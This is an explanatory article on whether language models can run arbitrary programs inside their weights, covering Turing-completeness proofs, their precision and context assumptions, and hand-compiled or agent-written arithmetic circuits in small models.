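# Can a language model run any program inside its weights? What the demonstrations show and what they do not

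## What it means for a language model to run a program

In March 2026, Christos Tzamos and colleagues announced in *Field Notes*, the blog of the applied-AI company Percepta, that they had built a computer inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They said it was "executing arbitrary C programs for millions of steps". C is a general-purpose programming language, so the claim means that a network of this type can run any software by itself, without the separate interpreter that language models normally call on for exact computation.

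Whether a language model can run any program inside its weights depends on what "run" means. Suppose a model receives "3 + 5" and prints 8. It may have memorized the answer from its training text. It may contain a circuit that only adds, or it may follow a general procedure that could also sort a list. Software around the model may also have passed the sum to a calculator. The output is the same in every case, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the network works.

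### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols from a fixed list. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), changes these vectors in a stack of layers, and converts the last vector into a score for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers that determine these operations. Training normally sets them, though a person or a compiler can also calculate them directly. They stay fixed while the model runs, so it cannot store intermediate results in them.

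The model stores intermediate results in the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it by a linear projection and adds its result back in. That result stays there until another layer cancels it, so the stream can fairly be pictured as a row of labelled slots, where an early layer puts a number in a slot and a much later layer reads it.

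Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from one token position to another. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of recipes for writing algorithms into weights by hand, give the standard definition. Every position j supplies a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j, and the current position i supplies a query vector q_i. The score of position j is

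s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where d is the length of the key vectors. A weighting function turns the scores into shares α_ij that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values in those shares, Σ_j α_ij v_j. In a language model, position i can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

With suitable weights, this formula becomes a lookup. Each position has a key that identifies it, and if a query matches one key far better than the others, the output is very nearly the value stored at that position. For example, suppose two earlier positions hold the values 3 and 5, and their scores are 4 and 0. The usual weighting function, softmax, makes each share proportional to e raised to the score. The shares are then about 0.982 and 0.018, and the lookup returns about 3.036. If the first score is 10 instead, it returns about 3.00009. Theoretical work often replaces softmax with hard-max attention,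 which gives the best match the entire share and returns exactly 3. The softmax error is small for one lookup, but it may matter over a million lookups that each depend on earlier ones.

The second part of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, replaces negative entries with zero (ReLU), and then multiplies and adds once more. That is enough for arithmetic on numbers that attention has already brought to the same position. Addition takes two hidden units, because ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) equals x + y. Yang and colleagues also list exact recipes for any Boolean function of a fixed number of bits and for the choice "if p then x, else y", but their recipe for multiplying two variable numbers is only approximate. In a loose analogy, MIT's Poggio Lab compares attention to a computer reading its memory and the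 feed-forward network to the processor.

### The forward pass and the decoding loop

A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and produces scores for the next token. Ordinary software then picks a token, appends it to the context (the text the model is given) and runs the network again, in a cycle called the decoding loop. Meijer's *Virtual Machinations* describes the two as separate functions. The first maps a sequence to its next token, and the second applies the first repeatedly to turn a prompt into a complete answer. The loop normally ends when the model emits a special stop token, but the definition in *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also allows generation to continue forever. A model needs this possibility to imitate programs that never end.

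A forward pass always has the same number of layers, however hard the problem is, but the decoding loop can continue as long as there is room in the context. Each pass reads what earlier passes wrote, so the context serves as memory, and Meijer compares it to a computer's RAM. However, a computer can overwrite its RAM, while a token stays the same once the loop has appended it. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), the post behind the Percepta announcement, compares the context to a notebook in which each step of a computation goes on a new line and nobody may edit the lines above. To change a variable from 3 to 8, the model writes the new value further down, and later lookups have to find the most recent entry. This record is an execution trace.

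Every language model needs software outside the network to run the loop. This software is part of what engineers call the harness. If it only picks the top-scoring token and appends it, it contributes nothing to the answer beyond the repetition. If it also stores variables or decides which instruction comes next, it does part of the computing, and any claim about what the weights compute must exclude that part.

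### An adder and an interpreter

A network that takes two numbers and returns their sum computes one function. Its weights can be called its program, and subtracting the numbers instead would require different weights. An interpreter is also a single fixed program, but its input includes a second program, which it runs.

A toy machine shows the difference. Its memory is a stack, a pile of numbers that grows and shrinks only at the top, and it has three instructions. PUSH n puts the number n on the stack. ADD removes the top two numbers and puts their sum in their place. PRINT outputs the top number. The machine starts at the first line of its program, goes down line by line and stops after the last. To compute 3 + 5, the user writes a program of four lines:

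| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PUSH 3 | 3 | |
| 2 | PUSH 5 | 3, 5 | |
| 3 | ADD | 8 | |
| 4 | PRINT | 8 | 8 |

Now insert PUSH 2 and a second ADD before the last line. The machine prints 10, and nobody has touched its rules.

A transformer can follow these rules with the parts described above. The program is in the prompt, one instruction per position, and each forward pass adds an entry to the trace. At step 3, one attention lookup fetches the third instruction from the prompt, and two more fetch the 3 and the 5 from the trace. A feed-forward network computes their sum and selects it as the result because the instruction is ADD. The output layer turns the result into the token "8", and the loop appends it to the trace. The network must also do some bookkeeping, computing from the trace which instruction is next and where the top of the stack is.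 The weights contain only the three rules and this bookkeeping, while the numbers 3 and 5 and the order of the instructions come from the prompt.

A correct answer to "3 + 5" is therefore weak evidence of which sort of network produced it. A better test is to give the network a program that nobody had in mind when the weights were set.

The claim that a machine can run any program always refers to a particular instruction set. The toy machine can run any program written in its own instruction set, but this is not very interesting because the instruction set is so limited. It has no way to jump back to an earlier line, so no program can loop, and every program stops after as many steps as it has lines.

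### Universality and finite memory

The interesting instruction sets are computationally universal, or Turing-complete, which means they can imitate any Turing machine, given unlimited time and memory. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate every other if it receives a description of the other machine on its tape.

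A language needs very little to be able to express any program. The one that Qiu and colleagues designed for their proof has two tapes of zeros and ones and seven types of instruction: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump to another line if the current cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, and halt. The toy machine could also run any program if it had a conditional jump and an unlimited memory whose cells it could read and write in any order.

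No physical computer has unlimited memory, so no laptop is strictly universal. People who call a laptop universal are setting aside its memory limit, since the same processor with more memory would carry the same computation further. It would be odd to hold language models to a stricter standard, so a finite context is not by itself an objection to the claim that a transformer is a general computer.

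Two other objections are stronger. The first is that the context leaves room for few steps. Meijer puts the largest input contexts in widespread use in early 2024 at 200,000 tokens. At one token per step, that allows at most 200,000 steps, which a processor that executes a billion instructions a second finishes in a fifth of a millisecond. The second is that the weights themselves can set the limit, in which case more memory does not help. For example, a circuit that adds six-digit numbers cannot add seven-digit numbers just because the context is longer; somebody has to build a larger circuit.

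A model cannot avoid the need for an interpreter by storing every program in its weights. Qiu and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many computable functions, while a finite network has a finite number of weights with a finite number of bits each. A model with a billion 16-bit weights holds two gigabytes, which is enough for many programs, especially short ones, but leaves out infinitely many others. The same is true of any larger model. Nor can the prompt list the right answer for every input, because a program may have infinitely many possible inputs and the prompt must be finite. A general machine must therefore receive its programs from outside and work through them.

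### Where the program sits and where the work happens

When a model acts as an interpreter, the program is in the prompt. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues) compares the input sequence to a punch card that holds both the instructions and the memory for data. The user can run another program by changing the input, without changing the weights.

The program can also be stored in the weights as a fixed circuit. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, calculates circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying fixed-length numbers and writes them into small pretrained language models. The user types the numbers and the sign between them. Such a model is closer to a pocket calculator than to a CPU, because the prompt can choose among the built-in operations but cannot supply a new algorithm.

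The program can also run outside the model, in a tool. For example, the model writes a line of Python that prints 3 + 5, and the harness stops generation, sends the line to an ordinary interpreter, and adds the result to the context as text. This is the usual arrangement, and it is sensible for most purposes, but the model still has to report the result correctly. Meijer describes a weather tool that returns 10,000°F and a model that reports 100°F without mentioning the change, because that value is more consistent with its training. A correct answer obtained through a tool is evidence about the tool and the model's ability to call it, but not evidence that the weights can execute the program.

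These arrangements can overlap. In one construction in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), the weights hold an encoded program. The network first writes that program into the context as data, and a fixed interpreter then decodes and executes it.

Wherever the program is stored, the computation can happen either within a single forward pass or across the decoding loop. In a single pass, the layers do the computation with no written intermediate steps, as in Sah's arithmetic circuits. Computation across the decoding loop leaves a trace. An interpreter could in principle work either way. With a few layers set aside for each instruction, one forward pass could run the four-line program above from start to finish. A program of four thousand lines would need a network a thousand times as deep, and a program that loops until some condition holds would need a depth that nobody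 can fix in advance. As Sah notes, loops without a preset bound therefore require a model that goes through its steps repeatedly, as the decoding loop does.

The phrase "inside its weights" can obscure where the program is and how it runs. For Percepta's system, it means that the interpreter is in the weights. The program is in the context, and running it takes many forward passes.

### Four claims

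"A language model can run any program" can mean any of four things, and people who argue about it often defend one and attack another.

The weakest claim is the existence claim, that some setting of a transformer's weights would run any program. Mathematicians establish it by proof. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, prove that one finite transformer can compute every computable function when given the right prompt and allowed to write out its intermediate steps. Their proof assumes that all arithmetic inside the network is exact, which is a standard assumption in this field but isn't true of any chip.

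The construction claim is that someone has written weights that run any program in a stated instruction set, within stated limits. The evidence for this claim is a file of weights that others can load and test. An existence proof is not enough, even when it describes the network in detail, because rounding may spoil the computation and the run may be too slow to be practical. As Tzamos puts it, "theoretical universality is not the same as practical execution." In many classical proofs, a single operation of a real machine becomes a long sequence of simulated steps.

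The learning claim is that ordinary training finds such weights. Training starts from roughly random weights and adjusts them gradually to reduce the error on a set of examples. It may never reach the weights that somebody wrote by hand, or it may settle on weights that fit the examples but fail on longer programs. *ALTA*, a framework that includes a compiler from symbolic programs to transformer weights, therefore treats what transformers can represent and what they can learn as separate questions.

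The released-model claim, which most readers will have in mind, is that language models as released reliably run the programs they are given, without tools. It does not follow from the learning claim, because training a small network only on execution traces is quite different from training a chatbot. Sah, who works with models of three to four billion weights, calls pretrained language models unreliable at exact multi-digit arithmetic unless they have tools or further training. Larger models may well do better, but running long computations reliably requires very high accuracy at each step. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

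Evidence for the released-model claim would also support the weaker claims, since a model that ran every program it was given would show that such weights exist and that training can find them. But evidence for a weaker claim does not establish the stronger ones. A proof that suitable weights exist leaves open whether anyone can write them down, and a working file of hand-written weights is no evidence about what training produces or what a commercial model does with a program in its prompt.

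## Proofs that transformers can compute anything, and their assumptions

The claim that some transformers can run any program rests on a series of proofs that began around 2019. Each proof describes a transformer that imitates a machine already known to be universal. These transformers differ from the ones on real hardware. Some use more digits of precision as a run gets longer, some have unlimited context, and some feed whole vectors back to the input where a language model would feed back one token. How much a proof applies to real language models depends mostly on these differences.

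### Imitating a Turing machine token by token

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave an early proof that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that computes the same function. If the Turing machine is universal, the transformer is an interpreter. The transformer needs no separate memory attached to the network, unlike designs such as the Neural Turing Machine.

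In this proof and several later ones, each pass of the decoding loop simulates one step of the Turing machine. An execution trace replaces the machine's tape. Each entry records the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and its new state. To take the next step, the transformer must find the symbol now under the machine's reading head. One attention lookup computes the head's position from the moves so far, and another finds the latest symbol written at that position.

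Computing the position is difficult because attention produces averages, not sums. When attention is spread evenly over t entries, it returns the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, divided by t. After 1,000 steps, cell 7 appears as 0.007 and cell 8 as 0.008. After a million steps, neighbouring cells differ by a millionth. The original proof allowed unlimited precision, which removes the problem. Later proofs use only log precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length of the run.

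Log precision sounds harmless, but it can demand a lot of a chip. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, use an encoding from earlier work that turns a number v into the vector

φ(v) = (v, 1, −v, −1) / √(2v² + 2).

This encoding suits averages because the pair of fractions 7/t and 1/t produces the same vector as the pair 7 and 1. Two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 if the numbers they encode are equal and less than 1 if they are not. For 999 and 1,000, the dot product is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less than 1, a difference that 64-bit numbers are precise enough to capture but 32-bit numbers are not. If the dot product is calculated in the obvious way in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers become impossible to tell apart before they reach 100. Each doubling of the range requires about four more bits, and no chip adds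 bits to its numbers while a program is running.

### What a single forward pass can do

The proofs above need the decoding loop. Without generated steps, a log-precision transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, as William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed.

TC⁰ is defined by circuits, each a network of simple gates that takes in a fixed number of bits. A problem is in TC⁰ if it can be solved for every input length by circuits with the same fixed number of levels, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. The circuits can include counting gates, which can switch on when at least half of their inputs are on. A transformer layer consists mainly of sums, products and comparisons of short numbers, which counting gates can do in a few levels, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed number of levels.

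TC⁰ includes nontrivial problems such as sorting and multiplying two long numbers. But most complexity theorists think it leaves out problems whose steps must happen one after another, such as running an arbitrary program for as many steps as its input has symbols. Nobody has proved this, so TC⁰ could in principle equal P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, though hardly anyone expects it to.

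Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) summarizes results showing that the same transformer can solve every problem in P if it may generate polynomially many tokens before it answers. A handful of tokens is probably not enough. Qiu and colleagues point out that, on a standard assumption in complexity theory, a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the input is too few for problems such as deciding whether a driver can get between two places on one-way streets. Extra layers also help. According to Li and Wang, a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide, without writing anything down, whether the points of a graph are connected.

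### One transformer for all programs

A proof that builds a separate transformer for each Turing machine does not show that one transformer can run every program. Qiu and colleagues show this by constructing a single transformer that interprets any program given in the prompt. It performs a constant number of operations per pass, and its weights occupy a constant number of bits.

In theory, such generality takes little extra computation. Qiu and colleagues cite a 1966 result by Hennie and Stearns that a universal machine can simulate t steps of any other Turing machine in about t log t steps. For a million steps, that means about 20 times as many, ignoring constants. However, Li and Wang list Qiu and colleagues' proof among those that still need more precision as the input grows. Its weights are short numbers, but the values the network calculates along the way get longer. The proof also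 uses hard-max attention, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real transformers use softmax and a bounded context.

### A one-instruction computer in ten layers

Giannou and colleagues chose a machine closer to an ordinary computer, and they used softmax. Their machine has numbered memory cells and a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c), which subtracts the content of cell a from that of cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, the machine jumps to line c; otherwise it continues to the next line. With unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to compute anything computable.

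A program to compute 3 + 5 starts with 3 in cell X, 5 in cell Y and 0 in a spare cell Z. Line 1, SUBLEQ(X, Z, 2), subtracts 3 from 0 and leaves −3 in Z. Line 2, SUBLEQ(Z, Y, 3), subtracts −3 from 5 and leaves 8 in Y.

The transformer receives all this as a matrix. Some columns hold the memory cells, others hold the instructions, and the first few form a scratchpad, where the network computes. Every column has an address, which is its column number in binary with −1 in place of 0. The dot product of two addresses equals their number of digits if they match and is at least 2 lower if they differ, so an attention lookup can find a column by its address. The scratchpad also contains the program counter, which is the address of the current instruction.

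Line 1 then takes one pass through ten layers. With five-bit integers, it goes as follows (the network stores −1 where the table has 0):

| Stage | Layers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | 1 | Attention copies the addresses X, Z and "line 2" to the scratchpad |
| Fetch the data | 1 | Two attention heads copy 00011 (3) from X and 00000 (0) from Z |
| Subtract | 3 | Feed-forward networks flip the bits of 3, add 1 to get 11101 (−3), and add this to 0 |
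| Write | 1 | Attention copies 11101 from the scratchpad to cell Z |
| Branch | 3 | The result is not positive, so the program counter becomes "line 2" |
| Clean up | 1 | A feed-forward network removes the errors left by softmax |

The loop feeds the whole matrix back into the network, and the next pass executes line 2. The program ends with an instruction that only jumps to itself, so further passes don't change the result, but something outside the network has to stop the loop.

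The last layer, the clean-up layer, corrects the small errors that softmax introduces. Many proofs avoid these errors by assuming hard-max attention. Every entry in the matrix should be −1, 0 or 1, and the layer rounds any entry that is off by less than a half to the correct value, so 0.97 becomes 1. Digital electronics handles noise the same way. Errors cannot accumulate as long as each pass keeps them below a half.

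The ten layers are enough to run a SUBLEQ program of any length. Giannou and colleagues also describe a richer instruction, FLEQ, which can call functions built into the network, such as matrix multiplication. It copies the result to a memory cell the programmer chooses. With FLEQ, networks of at most 13 layers can run a calculator, invert matrices and train a small neural network. Some of the functions are approximate. For example, the error in the calculator's square root is inversely proportional to the number of attention heads.

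The formal statement gives a width of the order of log n + log N for n columns and N-bit integers, but the matrix in the proof has 8 log n + 3N + 1 rows, which is 177 for 1,024 columns and 32-bit integers. More memory needs longer addresses, and both longer addresses and larger integers need more rows, so either change requires building a wider network. A four-bit version could not finish the sum above, because its largest integer is 7.

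Unlike the loop in a language model, this loop also passes vectors instead of tokens and overwrites memory cells. It is fair to call the result a programmable computer made of transformer layers, but running a chatbot that way would require changing how it generates text.

### A program stored in the weights

Giannou's machine receives its program with the input, whereas the looped transformer in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* decodes its program from its weights. A b × b block of those weights encodes the program as a pattern of zeros and copies of one small number, δ.

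The network reads the block using a row counter and a column counter. Multiplying the block by the column counter selects one column, whose entries are each 0 or δ. The network then subtracts δ from every entry and adds δ back to the one in the current row. Only that entry can now be above zero, and ReLU sets the rest to zero. Each loop reads one entry and advances the counters, so reading the whole block takes b² loops. An interpreter then runs the program at one Turing-machine step per loop, with the context as its tape.

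For a program of n bits, the proof sets b to n/(log₂ n)², rounded up. A program of 2²⁰ bits, or 128 kilobytes, needs a block of 2,622 by 2,622. Reading the block takes almost seven million loops before the program's first step. The construction was meant to show that the smallest set of weights that computes a function grows at the same rate as the length of the shortest program for it divided by the logarithm of that length, not to run fast. The weights have constant precision, but the values calculated from them are exact fractions. Attention is hard-max, and the context grows by one position per loop.

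### Constant precision and fixed systems

Li and Wang kept the precision constant by simulating a Post machine, which has a queue in place of a tape. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. A context window that always covers the last s tokens works the same way, because each new token pushes out the oldest. The transformer only has to read the symbol from the oldest token and the machine's state from the newest, then emit the next token. It never computes an address, so it needs no extra digits of precision.

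The theorem also shows that such a network, with a context window proportional to s, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with s cells of memory, for any s at least as large as the input. Many earlier proofs required a context as long as the whole run. Here the window only has to grow with the memory in use, which can be much smaller, since a program may run for a billion steps in a thousand cells.

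The method is slow because a queue moves in only one direction. To go back one cell, the machine has to cycle through the entire queue, so a computation of t steps in s cells takes on the order of t × s tokens. A million steps in a thousand cells would take about a billion tokens.

Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most of these universality theorems concern a family of transformers rather than one fixed transformer. If the context window or the precision has to grow with the input, each input length gets its own model, whereas a deployed model's window size and precision are fixed. Even Li and Wang's network needs its position encoding adjusted when the window gets longer, although an explicit formula gives the adjustment and the other weights don't change.

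Laptops have finite memory too, but that is only a partial reply, because a log-precision transformer needs new arithmetic as well as a longer context. Still, a processor with 64-bit addresses also has a largest address, and going beyond it would require a new chip design. The practical difference is the size of the limit, since 2⁶⁴ addresses are far more than anyone will install memory for, whereas a transformer with badly chosen encodings may fail at positions in the hundreds.

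Cui and colleagues add that how the harness handles a full context window matters as much as the network. If the harness replaces old text with a summary of fixed length, the system has only a constant amount of memory, however long it runs. If it slides the window along the text and appends each new token at the end, the memory can be as large as the input. If the harness can call a Python interpreter, the system is universal whatever the transformer does.

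Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with fixed finite precision can correctly compute all the sums 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on, even if it may write out intermediate steps. With finitely many digits, the rotary position encoding that many language models use starts to repeat, and the attention shares of some tokens round to zero. At some length the network can no longer distinguish one sum from another, although each has a different answer.

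This result does not contradict Li and Wang, whose network uses hard-max attention and gets a new position encoding for each window size. It also does not establish how long the sums must be before the network fails. As a remedy, Qiao and colleagues let a simple harness store the text outside the model and feed it in piece by piece. They prove that a finite-precision transformer can then imitate any Turing machine, with one harness cycle per step. This setup keeps the rules in the weights but moves the memory outside the network.

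### What the simulations cost

Turing machines are a poor model of how fast programs run on ordinary computers. To read a distant cell, a Turing machine has to move there one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can access it directly. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer may therefore take about t² steps on a Turing machine, and a transformer that simulates the Turing machine has the same slowdown.

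Li and colleagues have the transformer imitate a Word RAM directly. A Word RAM is an idealized computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step and handles numbers of w bits, where w grows with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. Whenever the program changes a memory cell, the transformer writes the cell's address and new value into its trace, bit by bit. To read a cell, it finds the latest entry with that address. Each instruction takes on the order of w² tokens, or w if the program does not multiply or divide. The lower figure is the best possible, because writing down a w-bit number takes about w tokens.

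For example, a good algorithm sorts 1,000 numbers in about 10,000 steps, with w at about 14. Ignoring constant factors, which may be large, the direct method needs 140,000 tokens, and simulating a Turing machine needs 100 million. At 100 tokens a second, the direct method would take about 23 minutes and the Turing machine simulation about eleven and a half days, while a laptop sorts the same numbers in well under a millisecond.

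The saving has its own conditions. The two versions with fixed width need log precision and depart from the standard design. One passes vectors back instead of tokens, and the other adds a recurrent layer, which updates a running state from token to token. In the version with fixed precision, the network gets wider as the input and the run get longer. The program is also built into the feed-forward layers, so each program has its own transformer. To get an interpreter, one would have to build in a program that is itself an interpreter and accept its added overhead.

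### From "universal in theory" to "language models are computers"

In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) draw the boldest conclusion from universality, that language models are "silicon computers that have learned their own operating system." They reject the "stochastic parrot" charge that language models only stitch together likely word patterns. Their argument uses an "Associative Turing Machine", which repeatedly queries a memory that returns whatever is most similar to the query, then uses the answer to update its state. They argue that a transformer is such a machine because attention reads the memory and the feed-forward network updates the state. In their account, training is a form of programming because it puts an algorithm into the weights.

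The first part of this is well supported. Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, shows that when queries and keys have length 1, softmax attention produces exactly the same weights as a classical associative memory that weights stored items by their distance from the query. He also reports that image classifiers with such memories in place of both parts of every layer stayed within two percentage points of an ordinary transformer's accuracy on three standard image datasets.

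For universality, Poggio and Buchet rely on a "Turing-Equivalence Theorem" that the post neither states formally nor proves. This gap isn't serious, because they could use a theorem from Qiu and colleagues or from Li and Wang instead.

The argument still fails at the next step, because the theorems prove that *some* weights make a transformer universal, while the conclusion is about the weights that a particular language model has. A transformer with all its weights set to zero still has queries, keys, values and feed-forward layers, and it goes through the same cycle of reading and updating, but it gives every token the same score whatever the prompt. The same architecture can also be given weights that only perform addition. Showing that a particular model is universal therefore requires examining that model, as Dale Schuurmans did in a proof about an existing Google model with an external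 memory.

It also matters where the program is, because a model whose program is in its weights may be unable to run any other. Attention layers compute their keys and values from each input, as Poggio's own review notes, and only the feed-forward layers have learned keys and values. Poggio and Buchet nonetheless place the program in the attention layers' keys and values and say that these are stored in the weights.

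The theorems do refute one version of the claim that language models are only parrots, namely that the transformer architecture prevents any model from doing more than matching patterns. Whether a trained model does more depends on its training.

### Whether training could find such weights

The theorems do little to show whether training would find such weights. Qiu and colleagues state that the existence of their transformer does not imply that transformers learn to imitate other machines in this way. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* is more relevant, because its theorem links small weights to short programs, and training usually penalizes large weights. However, the theorem concerns the best possible weights under such a penalty, not how training might reach them. Drawing weights at random does not reach them either. According to the same paper, as networks of this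 kind get larger, either independent random draws almost never produce a network with small weights, or almost all the networks drawn never output anything.

Qiao and colleagues go further and prove that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of reaching weights that do arithmetic correctly at every length, even with unlimited precision. Their proof uses the fact that attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs. In a fixed softmax transformer, changing any one token except the last in an input of length n changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. As inputs get longer, the scores for 1+1+…+1 and 2+1+…+1 therefore become almost equal, but to be correct the network must output different tokens for them at some point. This confines some of its weights to a range whose width shrinks to zero as length grows.

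The theorem assumes that training spreads its results smoothly over the possible weights, so that no exact setting has a positive probability. It also assumes that the network may write out its working in only a limited number of ways. Real weights are rounded numbers, so the first assumption does not strictly apply to them. More importantly, "every length" includes sums longer than any person or computer will ever write down, so the theorem does not rule out training finding weights that are right on every program short enough to run.

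## Single algorithms written into weights

People can calculate the weights for a single algorithm, such as reversing a word or adding two numbers, by hand or with a compiler instead of training a model. In 2026, language models began to write such weights too.

Researchers were writing rules into neural networks before the transformer existed. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, recalls that in the 1990s Towell and Shavlik turned logical rules into the layout and starting weights of a network, while Omlin and Giles programmed finite-state machines into recurrent networks. He also cites the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule. A very small network can run it exactly if the weights are written in, but networks of that size rarely learn to do so through training.

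### From a program to weights

For transformers, the best-known tools are RASP and Tracr. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. For each position, *select* marks the positions that meet some condition, and *aggregate* averages the values at those positions. Together they describe one attention head. Operations that do arithmetic and logic at a single position describe the feed-forward network.

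Tracr, presented by David Lindner and colleagues in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) notes that it was meant as a "laboratory for interpretability". Researchers studying how trained networks compute can use it to practise on networks whose workings they already know.

Reversing a word shows how the translation works. Suppose the prompt consists of a start marker, the letters c, a, t and an equals sign, and the model should continue with t, a, c. Number the positions from 0, so that the start marker is at 0, the letters are at 1 to 3 and the equals sign is at 4. If m is the position of the equals sign and p the position of the latest token, the model should copy the letter at position 2m − 1 − p:

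| Latest token | p | Position to copy | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 4 | 3 | t |
| t | 5 | 2 | a |
| a | 6 | 1 | c |
| c | 7 | 0 (start marker) | stop |

Two layers are enough to run this algorithm. Each token's vector marks its position in a row of slots, with a 1 in the slot for that position and 0 in the others. In the first layer, an attention head picks out the equals sign and copies its position. The weights give the equals sign a score of 100 and every other token a score of 0, so after softmax the equals sign gets nearly all of the attention.

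The feed-forward network then finds 2m − 1 − p by table lookup, with one hidden unit for every pair of m and p that can occur. The unit for m = 4 and p = 5 computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x is the slot for "the equals sign is at 4" and y is the slot for "the latest token is at 5". The result is 1 if both slots hold a 1, and 0 otherwise. An output weight sends that 1 to the slot for "copy from 2". In the second layer, an attention head uses these slots as its query, finds position 2 and copies the letter a. The output layer turns the letter into a token, and the start marker into the stop token.

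With slots for 20 positions, the network reverses any word of up to nine letters and needs 54 hidden units. The reasoning that it works applies to every such word, so there is no need to test them all. Reversing a ten-letter word requires more slots and units. Sorting the letters instead requires writing another RASP program and compiling it into a new set of weights.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions AdderBoard, a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, with both trained and hand-coded entries. Later compilers, such as ALTA, can also produce transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. Most of these networks are small and built for one purpose. It is harder to put an algorithm into an existing language model without disturbing everything else the model does.

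### Exact arithmetic inside an existing model

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write an addition algorithm into the weights of the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The agent also wrote a multiplication algorithm into the larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-1B.

The agent adds attention heads and feed-forward neurons to the model's existing layers. It also designs gates, numbers computed from the residual stream that multiply the output of the new parts. For addition, the gates open on the prompt "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number." On ordinary text they are exactly zero, so the new parts add nothing to the residual stream. In 54 of the 55 official sessions, the agent did not change any of the original weights.

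One addition module has 330 neurons and 90 heads in six layers. A head first checks that the word "Reply" is at the expected place in the prompt. Other heads measure how many digits the numbers have, and heads in the next layer use this length to fetch the two digits for the current column of the answer. Two further layers compute the carry. The last of them selects the digit (a + b + c) mod 10, where a and b are the two digits and c is the carry, and the decoding loop moves to the next column.

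The carry is the hard part because the model writes its answer from left to right. Before it writes the first digit, it has to compute whether the columns further right will produce a carry. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces one, a column that sums to 9 produces one only if it receives one, and a column that sums to 8 or less never produces one.

Rivadeneira Quintero designed the experiment to make accidental or selective success unlikely. In each session, the agent could make at most 50 calls to the model, each with up to 512 prompts. It could run addition only up to 12 digits and multiplication only up to 6. For longer numbers, it could ask for its accuracy at each length on a hidden validation set, but it never saw the problems. Before the first session, he fixed the test problems and the success criteria and recorded cryptographic fingerprints of both. A frozen program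 then ran the final test once for each module. For addition, it used 100 problems at each length from 1 to 30 digits.

All ten addition modules scored 100% at every length tested. All ten multiplication modules scored 100% on numbers of 13 to 20 digits, which are at least twice as long as any the agent could try. On one problem multiplying two 20-digit numbers, the original Qwen model returned an incorrect 24-digit answer, while all five modified models returned the correct 40-digit product.

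He compared the modules with LoRA, a cheap method of training that adjusts a small set of additional weights. It received 25,600 practice examples, as many as the agent could have run within its budget:

| Task and model | Digits | Agent-written | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1–12 | 100% | 91.5% |
| Addition, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–20 | 100% | 13.0% |
| Addition, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21–30 | 100% | 0.0% |
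| Multiplication, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–20 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Multiplication, Gemma-3-1B | 13–20 | 100% | 0.4% |

The LoRA figures for addition come from the validation set. The comparison fairly shows what ordinary fine-tuning does with short examples, but not the best that training can do. Rivadeneira Quintero notes that better training methods exist for longer inputs. The agent also started with more knowledge, since it knew how multiplication works and its manual recorded designs that had succeeded in trial sessions. The official multiplication sessions tested whether a fresh agent could turn a documented design into working weights.

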